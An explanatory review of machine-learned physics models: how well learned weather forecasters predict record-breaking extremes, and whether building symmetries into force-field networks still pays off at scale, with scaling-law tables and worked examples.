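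On parts of the recordings not used in training, the networks predicted accelerations with an $R^2$ above 0.99. An accurate total can hide errors in the separate forces, so Yu and colleagues also calculated each particle's mass in two ways, from its drag and from its interactions with others, and the two results agreed.

The forces contradicted two common assumptions. The surrounding plasma screens a particle's charge, so its force fades quickly beyond a certain distance. Theorists usually assume that this distance depends only on the plasma, but Yu and colleagues found that it grows with the size of the particles. The second assumption, which comes from the simplest theory, is that a particle's charge is proportional to the cube root of its mass, a power of 0.33. They found powers between 0.30 and 0.80, which rose with gas pressure.

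The networks did not produce these relations by themselves. To get the charges and distances, Yu and colleagues fitted the learned forces with the standard formula for screened charges,

$$F=\frac A\rho\left(\frac1\rho+\frac1\lambda\right)e^{-\rho/\lambda},$$

where $\rho$ is the horizontal distance between two particles at the same height, $\lambda$ is the screening distance and $A$ depends on their charges. The formula fitted well but with small systematic errors, probably because it leaves out the wakes. Yu and colleagues therefore advise care in interpreting the charges and screening distances that it gives.

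## Can a learned model forecast weather that has never been recorded?

The equations for the atmosphere are well established, but they are much harder to solve than those for the planets. Solving them takes a supercomputer, and the forecasts soon become inaccurate. Since 2022, engineers have trained neural networks on past weather, and these networks now usually forecast ordinary weather better than models that solve the equations. Heat records over land are broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, so forecasters need to know whether the networks can predict weather outside the range of their training data.

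### Forecasting from equations and from examples

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis. A computer divides the air into cells, solves the equations of motion to find the state a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches the forecast date. HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, uses cells about 9 km wide in 137 layers (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). Processes too small for the cells, such as the rising air in a thundercloud, need approximate formulas called parameterisations. Modellers choose some of the constants in these formulas to match observations, so physics-based models are also partly empirical.

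Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so the European Centre also runs its model 50 times from slightly different starting states and uses this ensemble to estimate how probable each outcome is.

A learned model replaces the equations with a network trained on many examples of how one state of the atmosphere follows another. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes two states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Each state consists of 227 numbers, such as temperatures and winds at various heights, for each of about a million points on the globe, or 236 million in all.

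The training examples come from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, and developers mostly use the years since 1979. At four states a day, 39 years supply only about 57,000 states. A method that searched for similar states of the whole atmosphere would be unlikely to find a close match among so few examples, because each state has so many dimensions. But air behaves in much the same way in different regions, so a single state contains many examples of how local weather develops.

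*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned model, once trained, can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast beat HRES on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures of skill. GenCast, a learned model that produces an ensemble, beat the European ensemble on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

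Learned models are also good at predicting where tropical cyclones will go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested them on 41 cyclones from 2025 in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). For about 90 per cent of the storms, FGN, a newer Google DeepMind ensemble also known as WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the European ensemble did. GenCast did so for 78 per cent. But both tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

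### Zhang's test on record-breaking weather

Most of these scores average over all kinds of weather, and extremes contribute little to them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues therefore looked only at record-breaking weather. For each point on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data. The weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, counting each point and time separately.

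GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records. These errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, while those of HRES grew much less. The pattern was the same in 2018.

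Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks predict as if there were a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to an "implicit ceiling" and says models based on physical laws have no such limit. The nearest-neighbour method has a strict ceiling of this kind, and a network might have a milder one.

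The networks can, however, forecast values beyond local records. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the test on a coarser grid, with records up to 2019. Two days ahead, GraphCast predicted 3,888 heat records for 2020, about half the 7,754 in ERA5, and about three quarters of its predictions were correct.

### Why an average falls short on extreme days

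Models like GraphCast are usually trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of all the possible outcomes. A forecast that predicts too few extremes may therefore still be the best possible by that measure.

Suppose that, given everything we can measure today, the temperature in a city later this week follows a bell curve with mean $\mu=38$ °C and standard deviation $\sigma=2$ °C. The record is 40 °C. The ideal forecast is then 38 °C. If we look only at days hotter than some threshold $u$, the mean temperature on those days is

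$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to the left of $z$. The table gives the results:

| Days included | Share of days | Mean temperature | Shortfall of the ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 °C | 0 |
| Above the record of 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| At least 2 °C above the record | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
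| At least 4 °C above the record | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The forecast has no bias over all days, but it is always too cool on days selected for their heat, and the shortfall grows almost linearly with the margin, as in Zhang's results. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that, in general, raising the threshold never reduces the expected shortfall. The ideal forecast in this example never predicts a record, although records occur on 16 per cent of such days. Errors that grow with the size of the record are therefore not evidence of a ceiling.

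The argument does not explain why HRES did better. A single run of a perfect physics model would be one random draw from the same bell curve. The draw does not depend on what the weather then does, so on record days it would also average 38 °C and fall 3.1 °C short. It would predict the right number of records, but often on the wrong days. Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's success on records to a single physical run not shrinking towards the mean, but that alone cannot reduce the average shortfall. To do better, HRES must have used better information, been biased towards extremes, or had an easier target.

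HRES did lean towards extremes for heat, predicting 1.5 times as many heat records in 2022 as occurred, according to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It missed 47 per cent of the records, and 65 per cent of its predicted records were false alarms. Aurora, a learned model, missed 73 per cent of the records, but only 29 per cent of its predictions were false alarms. A test restricted to observed records leaves out the false alarms, so it rewards a forecaster who predicts extremes every day. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

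Zhang, who led the original study, also co-wrote this one, which concludes that HRES's lead on records appears to be specific to tests of that kind. The alternative score that most favoured the learned models is also biased, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might reasonably prefer HRES's many false alarms to Aurora's many misses.

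A forecast that is reliably too cool can also be useful, because users can learn to correct it. In their June study, Biegert and colleagues used past forecasts and outcomes to turn each model's single prediction into a set of probabilities, applying the same method to every model. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi usually gave the most information about extremes, including records. The correction used data from the test year, so the scores show the forecasts' potential, not what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

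### Forecasting the probability of a record

Newer learned models, including GenCast and WeatherNext 2, produce ensembles directly, so they can give a record a probability even when their average stays below it. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these with the European ensemble for land in 2022. Their main score for heat compares the forecast's cumulative probability $F(z)$ with the observed temperature $x$ above a threshold $u$:

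$$\int_u^\infty\big[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}\big]^2\,dz .$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}$ is 1 if the observation is at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. In the example of the city, with $u=40$ °C, the honest forecast of 38 ± 2 °C scores 1.7 if the temperature reaches 42 °C and about 0.01 if no record is set. A forecaster who adds 4 °C to every forecast scores 0.45 on the hot day but 1.2 on each day without a record. Days without a record are far more common, so exaggerating no longer improves the average score.

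At the old record, all four learned systems scored better than the European ensemble for both heat and cold at every lead time from two to ten days. Two days ahead, they improved on it by 18 to 34 per cent for heat and 34 to 41 per cent for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were smaller, at 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold.

The researchers then raised the threshold above the old record, measuring the increase in units of the usual year-to-year variation in the local monthly extreme. At two units, the advantage in two-day forecasts of heat grew to between 55 and 62 per cent. The advantage for cold generally persisted, and only one system fell behind, at ten days. The systems did worse on wind. Three led at the old record, but two lost their lead for the most extreme winds ten days ahead, and the lightweight GenCast-mini did worse than the European ensemble throughout.

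The impressive heat figure is based on only 28 cases of record heat at two units, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from days without a record. The European ensemble predicted heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so it was heavily penalised for false alarms. On the 28 record cases, WeatherNext 2 scored worse than the European ensemble on a standard measure of the whole forecast.

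Avoiding false alarms takes skill, but predicting the records that happen is stronger evidence of extrapolation, and the cold records provide some of that evidence. On the 203 most extreme cases, two days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average score beyond the threshold was 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the European ensemble.

Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and the version of GenCast in daily use on heat in the same year. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the European ensemble's probabilities for heat records by 24 per cent, and GenCast by 21 per cent. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the European ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. During the heatwave of July 2022, when Britain first reached 40 °C, every member of the European ensemble forecast temperatures that were too low for London, even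 12 hours ahead. GenCast still assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

### Two versions of the truth

These comparisons need an estimate of the actual weather at every point on the globe. The two main candidates are ERA5 and the analysis from which HRES starts, neither of which is a direct measurement. The analysis has a finer grid than ERA5 (9 km instead of 31 km) and comes from a newer version of the European model. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

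The choice can reverse the ranking of the models. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the records that ERA5 contains for 2020 and measured the typical error of the two-day forecasts against each dataset:

| Records | Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Heat | GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Cold | HRES | 2.51 °C | 1.25 °C |
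| Cold | GraphCast | 2.00 °C | 1.69 °C |
| Wind | HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind | GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

GraphCast predicted record temperatures better than HRES when both were judged against ERA5, but worse when both were judged against the analysis. Researchers usually judge each model against its own dataset, as Zhang and colleagues did in their main test. In this table, that would mean comparing HRES's 0.87 °C with GraphCast's 1.42 °C. Zhang and colleagues also judged both models against the analysis, and HRES again did better, as the right-hand column suggests it would. The choice of target can therefore account for HRES's lead on temperature records, but not its lead on wind records, where it had the smaller error against both datasets.

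Probability forecasts have the same problem. When scored against the analysis, three of Van Velthoven's four learned systems generally lost their lead for heat at the old record, though they mostly regained it further out. WeatherNext 2, whose last stage of training used the analysis, did well against it. Wessel and colleagues tested an ERA5-trained GenCast on data from 2020 and found it the worst of their models when scored against the analysis, but clearly better than the European ensemble when scored against ERA5. Each network had learned the peculiarities of its own training data, so its score depended on the dataset used to check it.

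Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for heat records were better than the European ensemble's by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours. About half of the station records were still hotter than any member of either learned ensemble predicted, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the European ensemble. A grid cell cannot reproduce every local hot spot, so gridded forecasts will miss some station records.

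The best learned ensembles have at least matched the leading physics ensemble at forecasting heat beyond the local record, although the evidence covers a single year. Physics-based models may still have an advantage for the strongest winds. Messori and colleagues, who reviewed 73 published papers, are more cautious and find that physics-based models still lead on record-breaking events. But only a handful of those papers tested models on such events, nearly always models that give a single prediction, and the review left out preprints such as the October studies.

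### Storms and rain without precedent

Forecasting a local record is a fairly mild test of extrapolation. A temperature of 40 °C was new to London but not to Seville, and the same network was trained on data from both. A harder test is to remove a kind of weather from the training data for every location.

Messori and colleagues describe two experiments that tested networks on conditions missing from their training data. In 2019 Sebastian Scher and Gabriele Messori trained a network on Edward Lorenz's three-equation model of convection, a standard example of chaos. The network reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly when the training data covered all of it, but predicted very poorly in a region of possible states that they had left out. In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues trained the weather model FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones, and it predicted poorly for storms of Category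 5, the highest class. Zhang and colleagues note that it did much better when its training data included such storms. So the network could learn to predict violent storms from examples of them, but not from weaker storms alone.

Forecasts of the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 were more encouraging. The rain was about twice as heavy as any in the region's training data, yet GraphCast and the European Centre's own learned model, AIFS, predicted it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar events elsewhere in the world that were in the training data, and call the transfer "translocation". A physics-based model needs no earlier example from any region, although its grid and parameterisations may still prevent it from getting the intensity right.

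Storms that behave unusually can be as difficult to forecast as unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models, but fell short on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Relying on typical behaviour can also help. When a cold front crossed the American High Plains in December 2022, learned models predicted its arrival better than physics-based ones, which moved the front too slowly. Russ Schumacher and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned how fast such fronts usually travel. But the networks missed how abruptly the temperature fell, by 13.8 °C in ten seconds at one point.

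### Joining equations to learned parts

Some models combine the two approaches. NeuralGCM, from Google, solves the equations physicists trust most, those for the large-scale motion of the air, and uses a neural network in place of the approximate formulas known as parameterisations. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) describes its skill as comparable to that of the ensembles in daily use.

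A learned model can also guide a physics-based one. Canadian forecasters improved their forecasts by nudging the large-scale winds and temperatures in their physics model towards GraphCast's predictions, while the equations supplied the fine detail. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers ran a detailed regional physics model inside a global forecast. When Pangu-Weather supplied the global forecast instead of an American physics model, the regional model gave useful predictions of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead instead of three. Both methods combine the networks' skill at placing large weather systems with the equations' skill at working out how intense the weather within them becomes.

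The simplest hybrid corrects the output of a physics model with statistics from its past errors. Wessel and colleagues corrected the European ensemble this way, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of heat records in 2022 that were hotter than every member of the ensemble fell from around 40 per cent to between 9 and 16 per cent, about the same as for the learned ensembles. Many of the misses must therefore have come from regular local errors and too narrow a spread rather than from a failure of the equations in extreme heat. The corrected ensemble still gave less accurate probabilities for records than the learned ones.

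### The physics inside the training data

A learned model that contains no physical equations still depends on them through its training data. Thermometers, balloons and satellites do not measure every quantity at every point and height, so ERA5 fills the gaps with a 2016 version of the European physics model. This model forecasts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, the available observations are used to correct the forecast, and the next forecast starts from the corrected state. Where observations are sparse, the values in ERA5 come largely from the model's equations.

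A network trained on ERA5 learns from winds, pressures and temperatures that already fit together roughly as physics requires. This is a clear case of theory entering through the data, as Termine and colleagues describe. Most learned models also depend on a physics model for each forecast, because they start from its analysis of the current weather. A few newer ones start directly from observations.

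Learned models can nonetheless forecast better than the physics model used to produce their training data, ERA5. One likely reason is that ERA5 uses observations to correct the physics model's output at every step. A network trained to predict the next corrected state can learn to correct some of the physics model's regular errors while reproducing what it gets right.

The network also learns errors in its training data that the observations did not correct. ERA5 makes the peak winds of tropical cyclones too weak, so a model that matched it perfectly would still underestimate a hurricane's peak winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast still predicted storm intensities close to ERA5's after further training on the newer analysis, which has stronger winds. The models' storms may therefore be too weak as much because of the data as because of any difficulty with extrapolation.

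### Weather in a changed climate

Both October studies tested forecasts for 2022, at most a few years after the models' training data ended. The climate had changed little in that time, and developers can keep adding recent years to the training data, but they can't add records from the climate of 2080. A model simulating that climate must work in conditions that are unfamiliar everywhere at once, so its training data may contain no suitable example from another region.

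The laws of motion and heat will be the same in a warmer world, so physics-based models have a firmer basis for forecasting weather that has never been recorded. Their parameterisations are less reliable, because modellers have tuned them to the present climate. The learned part of a hybrid such as NeuralGCM has the same weakness.

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (2026) lists adding simulated extremes to the training data as one possible remedy. Physics-based models can generate heatwaves and storms that have not yet happened, including those of a much warmer climate. Messori and colleagues say that training on warmer climates is still largely untested as a way to improve forecasts of unprecedented weather. Such training would also make the network depend even more on the physics models, because there are no observations of that future climate with which to correct their mistakes.

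There is also little evidence about rain. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable in many regions, and the October studies covered only temperature and, in one case, wind. Almeida and colleagues found that learned models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain. Temperature varies smoothly over large areas, but a cloudburst can flood one valley and miss the next, so the results for heat are a poor guide to how well these models would predict an unprecedented flood.

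## Should known physics be built into a network when data are plentiful?

Chemists can compute new training examples for as long as they can pay for the computer time, whereas weather forecasters are limited to existing records of past weather. Open Molecules 2025, a public dataset, holds over 100 million calculations, each giving the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Together the calculations took about six billion hours of processor time. With this many examples, a network might learn the relevant physics by itself, so building it in might be wasted effort.

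### The bitter lesson and its critics

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that when researchers build their own knowledge into a program, it usually helps at first but later holds the program back. General methods that can use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, then overtake it. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

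Sutton's explanation is that a research project lasts only a few years, so computing power seems fixed and adding knowledge looks like the only way to improve. But if computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering things, and lists symmetries among the discoveries they should leave out.

One of Sutton's own examples supports building in some structure. He writes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain invariances, but convolution means looking for the same small pattern at every position in an image, so it is a built-in symmetry. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection, and also doubted that computing power would keep growing so cheaply. Some computer architects were reporting that the time for a single chip's computing power to double had risen from one year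 to twenty. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Developers have since kept increasing computation by using more chips and more electricity.

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, replied in April 2019 that Sutton had left out the role of data. A flexible model needs human assumptions to fill the gaps in its data, so it needs few when data are plentiful. A Go program can generate unlimited data by playing against itself, because the rules of Go provide a perfect simulator, but no such simulator exists for city traffic. Welling also expected models that represent cause and effect to work better in unfamiliar conditions.

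Even the success of language models is an uncertain example of the bitter lesson. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an ICLR blog post, quotes Sutton's later remark that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

The knowledge in Sutton's examples was mostly approximate. A chess master's rules of thumb have exceptions, as do rules of pronunciation. But physicists know of no exception to the rule that an isolated molecule behaves the same way whichever direction it faces. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes a reply to Sutton, the "Bittersweet Lesson", which holds that symmetries and conservation laws are truths about the world and remain essential in models of physical systems. Building in an exact truth cannot bias a network toward wrong predictions,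 although it may make the network slower or harder to train. The forces between atoms are a good test because the symmetry is exact and the data are plentiful.

### Turning a water molecule

To simulate a molecule, chemists calculate the force on each atom, move the atoms a tiny step, and repeat. They usually get accurate forces from density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of the electrons. The computing time typically grows as the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take eight times as long. Networks trained on the results can be thousands of times faster.

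Suppose that the oxygen atom of a water molecule is at the origin and that one hydrogen atom is on the $x$-axis, slightly too far away. The force on this hydrogen pulls it back, and might be $(-2,0,0)$ in some unit. If we give the molecule a quarter turn, so that the hydrogen is on the $y$-axis, the force must become $(0,-2,0)$, while the energy stays the same. For any rotation $R$ of the atoms' positions $\mathbf x$,

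$$\mathbf F(R\mathbf x)=R\,\mathbf F(\mathbf x),\qquad E(R\mathbf x)=E(\mathbf x).$$

A network whose predicted forces obey the first equation is equivariant. An ordinary network trained on only the first orientation might predict $(0.3,-1.7,0.1)$ for the second.

Designers can guarantee equivariance through the architecture. For example, they can let the network learn only how strongly each pair of atoms interacts, as a function $\varphi$ of the distance between them:

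$$\mathbf F_i=\sum_j\varphi\big(|\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j|\big)\,(\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j).$$

A rotation $R$ leaves every distance unchanged and rotates every difference $\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j$ by $R$, so it also rotates the total force by $R$. This symmetry is a hard bias because no parameter setting can break it.

These simple arrows lose information, however. If an atom has two identical neighbours on opposite sides, their arrows cancel, and the sum is the same as if the atom had no neighbours. More elaborate equivariant networks therefore also pass on higher-order tensors, which can record the axis along which the neighbours lie. These do not cancel, but they take more computation.

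The alternative is to let an ordinary network learn the symmetry. Engineers can show it each molecule in many orientations, a form of data augmentation, or add a penalty for inconsistent predictions to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\,\big\|\mathbf F(R\mathbf x)-R\,\mathbf F(\mathbf x)\big\|^2 .$$

Both methods favour equivariant functions without excluding others, so they are soft biases.

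### Power laws for four networks

If Sutton is right, an ordinary network should catch up with equivariant ones as computing power grows. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found the opposite. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules from the new collection, with each molecule shown once. All four pass messages between nearby atoms. One has no rotational symmetry built in, and the other three are equivariant but differ in how much geometry they can represent. For each kind, the lowest error $L$ that they reached with an amount of computation $C$ closely followed a power law:

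$$L=F\,C^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $C$ is measured in units of $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, and $L$ combines the errors in energy and force. The factor $F$ is the error at one unit, and the exponent $\gamma$ sets how quickly more computation reduces it. The last three columns follow from the fitted values:

| Network | Geometry it works with | $F$ | $\gamma$ | Extra computation to halve the error | Error at 1,000 units | Error at 1 million units |
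|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Unconstrained | 0.928 | 0.142 | 132 times | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| EGNN | Arrows | 0.775 | 0.173 | 55 times | 0.23 | 0.071 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among four atoms | 0.488 | 0.255 | 15 times | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.703 | 0.403 | 6 times | 0.043 | 0.0027 |

With one unit of computation, the plain network's error is 1.3 times eSEN's. With a thousand units it is 8 times as large, and with a million it would be nearly 50 times as large. To match eSEN's error at a thousand units, the plain network would need about $2\times10^{24}$ operations, which is over two million times as many as eSEN uses and approaches the number used to train a large language model. With enough computation, a better exponent also makes up for a higher initial error. GemNet-OC's error is lower than eSEN's up to about 12 units and higher beyond that.

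The figures for a million units are extrapolations, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh enlarged their networks only until each filled the memory of one graphics processor. They also assumed that the error could fall to zero. This fitted their results, but the power law must eventually fail if the calculated forces that the networks are trained to predict contain any numerical noise.

The advantage also appears when the amount of data limits accuracy. The error then falls as $D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of atoms in the training set and $\beta$ is 0.31 for the plain network, 0.39 for EGNN, 0.50 for GemNet-OC and 0.75 for eSEN. To reduce this error tenfold, chemists with 34 million molecules would need about 57 billion for the plain network (1,700 times as many) and 730 million for eSEN (22 times as many). A collection that is plentiful for eSEN can therefore be scarce for the plain network.

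A penalty did not have the same effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the plain network to give correctly rotated answers for each molecule and five rotated copies of it. The network learned a little more from each molecule, but the exponent for computation stayed at about 0.14. Because each molecule took six times as much computation, the error for a given amount of computation rose by roughly 29 per cent. Averaging the trained network's predictions over several orientations improved $F$ but not the exponent.

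Rotational symmetry itself may not cause the better exponents. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have this symmetry, but their exponents differ from one another far more than EGNN's differs from the plain network's. Most of the gain must come from the richer geometry that the better networks can represent. In line with this, eSEN's exponent improved when the highest order of its tensors rose from 2 to 4.

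Counting dimensions does not explain the gain either. Ten atoms have 30 coordinates, and ignoring orientation removes only three. In the nearest-neighbour formula, that would raise the data exponent by about a tenth, but the measured exponent for eSEN is more than twice that for the plain network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make a similar point and say that the effect still needs a theory.

### Transformers without built-in geometry

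Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, reported a better result for general-purpose networks. They took the transformer design of Llama 2, a language model, and fed it the atoms' types and raw coordinates. They did not specify which atoms were neighbours or build in the rule that rotating a molecule should rotate the forces. They trained their largest version, which had a billion parameters, on four million molecules with the same computing budget as an eSEN network with six million parameters. Its errors in energy and force were competitive with eSEN's.

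To test whether the network had learned rotational symmetry, the researchers rotated the forces it predicted for a molecule and compared them with the forces it predicted for the rotated molecule. The average cosine of the angle between the two was above 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement. But a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so a network can pass this test without being as consistent as an equivariant one.

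The transformer's attention scores, which measure how strongly one atom's representation influences another's, also came to depend on the distance $r$ between atoms. In the early layers, they fell roughly as $1/r^2$, like an electrical force, and in later layers as $1/r$, like an electrical energy. An attention score is not a force, so the resemblance could be accidental. To test this, Kreiman and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial energies that fell as $1/r$, $1/r^2$ or $1/r^4$. The attention scores fell more steeply when the energy did, and came closer to the true power as the networks and data sets grew.

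A better-designed penalty can also help. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) applied one to a transformer's internal representation of a molecule instead of to its final predictions. A small second network learns how a rotation should change this representation, and the penalty grows with the difference between the expected change and the actual one. With a million training molecules, the average force error was 255 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), compared with 600 for a similar transformer trained on rotated copies without the penalty. This comparison may overstate the penalty's benefit, because the larger networks trained on rotated copies did worse than the small one, which suggests that they needed more training.

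After much longer training, Elhag and colleagues' largest transformer, with 302 million parameters, reached a force error of 14.7 meV/Å. The small energy-conserving version of eSEN reached 11.1, and a medium-sized eSEN reached 6.8. The transformer had a slightly lower energy error per atom than the small eSEN and was faster, processing about 25,000 atoms a second compared with 15,000. For a fairer comparison, the team had given the transformer the distances between atoms, so it was no longer free of geometry.

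Outside chemistry, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, trained two transformers to predict how solid objects fall and collide. One was equivariant and the other was not, but they were otherwise as alike as possible. With $C$ now in single operations, the fitted errors were

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}} .$$

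The exponents agree within their uncertainties. At every budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one, which would need about 13 times as much computation to match it. Unlike the gap Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found, this one did not widen with scale. Extrapolated, the two curves would cross at about $10^{27}$ operations, but the uncertainties are too large to support that prediction.

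### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the networks the researchers compared. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train ordinary transformers stably, so they used a plain message-passing network, which got worse as they added layers. That network may therefore be a poor representative of networks without built-in symmetry. Kreiman and colleagues used a much stronger transformer but compared it with eSEN at only one budget. Two networks can have equal errors at one budget and still improve at different rates, so their result does not contradict a difference in exponents.

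Collisions also pose a different kind of problem, because the force changes almost instantly when two objects touch, and the hard part is to detect where they touch. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant transformer could represent free fall very compactly but needed many non-geometric numbers to handle collisions. A built-in symmetry might then help at the start without making the rest of the problem easier. Their ordinary transformer also had some physics built in, because both transformers moved each object as a rigid body, which had improved the predictions substantially in early trials.

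Counting arithmetic operations can be misleading, because graphics processors carry out some operations much faster than others. Brehmer and colleagues found that two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, which could cancel most of a 13-fold advantage. Kreiman and colleagues' billion-parameter transformer trained and ran faster than eSEN, which had less than a hundredth as many parameters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also measured training time on identical hardware, and eSEN still had the best exponent.

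Finally, the experiments differed in how often they repeated their training data. When Brehmer and colleagues trained on a small data set thousands of times, randomly rotating the examples made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one, but it made no difference when every example was new. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh repeated 1 per cent of their molecules a hundred times. In that test, random rotations stopped the plain network from overfitting, but eSEN's lead over it kept growing as computation increased.

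### Energy that appears from nowhere

An accurate force on each atom is not enough for a long simulation. The forces must also conserve energy, and they do so automatically if a network predicts only the energy and takes the forces from its slope:

$$\mathbf F_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial\mathbf x_i}.$$

An atom that goes round a loop then gains no energy, because the energy at its starting point has not changed. Many networks predict the forces directly instead, which is faster but loses this guarantee. If such a network is wrong by 10 meV/Å, about the size of the errors above, and the error always pushes an atom forward around a loop 1 Å long, the atom gains 0.01 eV per circuit. At ten circuits per picosecond, it gains 10 eV in 100 picoseconds, about twice the energy needed to break a bond in water.

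Equivariance does not prevent this, since the false force can rotate with the molecule. Energy conservation is a separate prior, which Noether's theorem links to time-translation symmetry. Building it in can also improve accuracy. Elhag and colleagues list a force error of 11.1 meV/Å for the small eSEN model that derives its forces from the energy, compared with 13.0 meV/Å for the version that predicts them directly.

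Kreiman and colleagues first tested their transformer in simulations at a fixed temperature, where a simulated heat bath can remove surplus energy. Over 100 picoseconds (200,000 steps), the spread of distances between atoms matched that of a larger learned model well for ten molecules. In simulations without the heat bath, the energy drifted badly when a version of the transformer predicted forces directly. They then trained the transformer further to derive its forces from the energy, and the drift disappeared in tests on five molecules. This extra training was less stable, but it shows that engineers can add a hard constraint after a general-purpose network has learned most of what it needs from data.

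### Protein structure from AlphaFold 2 to SimpleFold

Designers of programs that predict protein structures have moved away from built-in geometry. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, keeps a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids in a protein. Distances in space constrain one another. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C are between 1 and 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates each pair using all the triangles that contain it. This is a soft bias, because nothing forces the numbers to describe possible distances. The updates also take a lot of computation, since each such layer has to process about a billion ordered triples for a protein of 1,000 amino acids.

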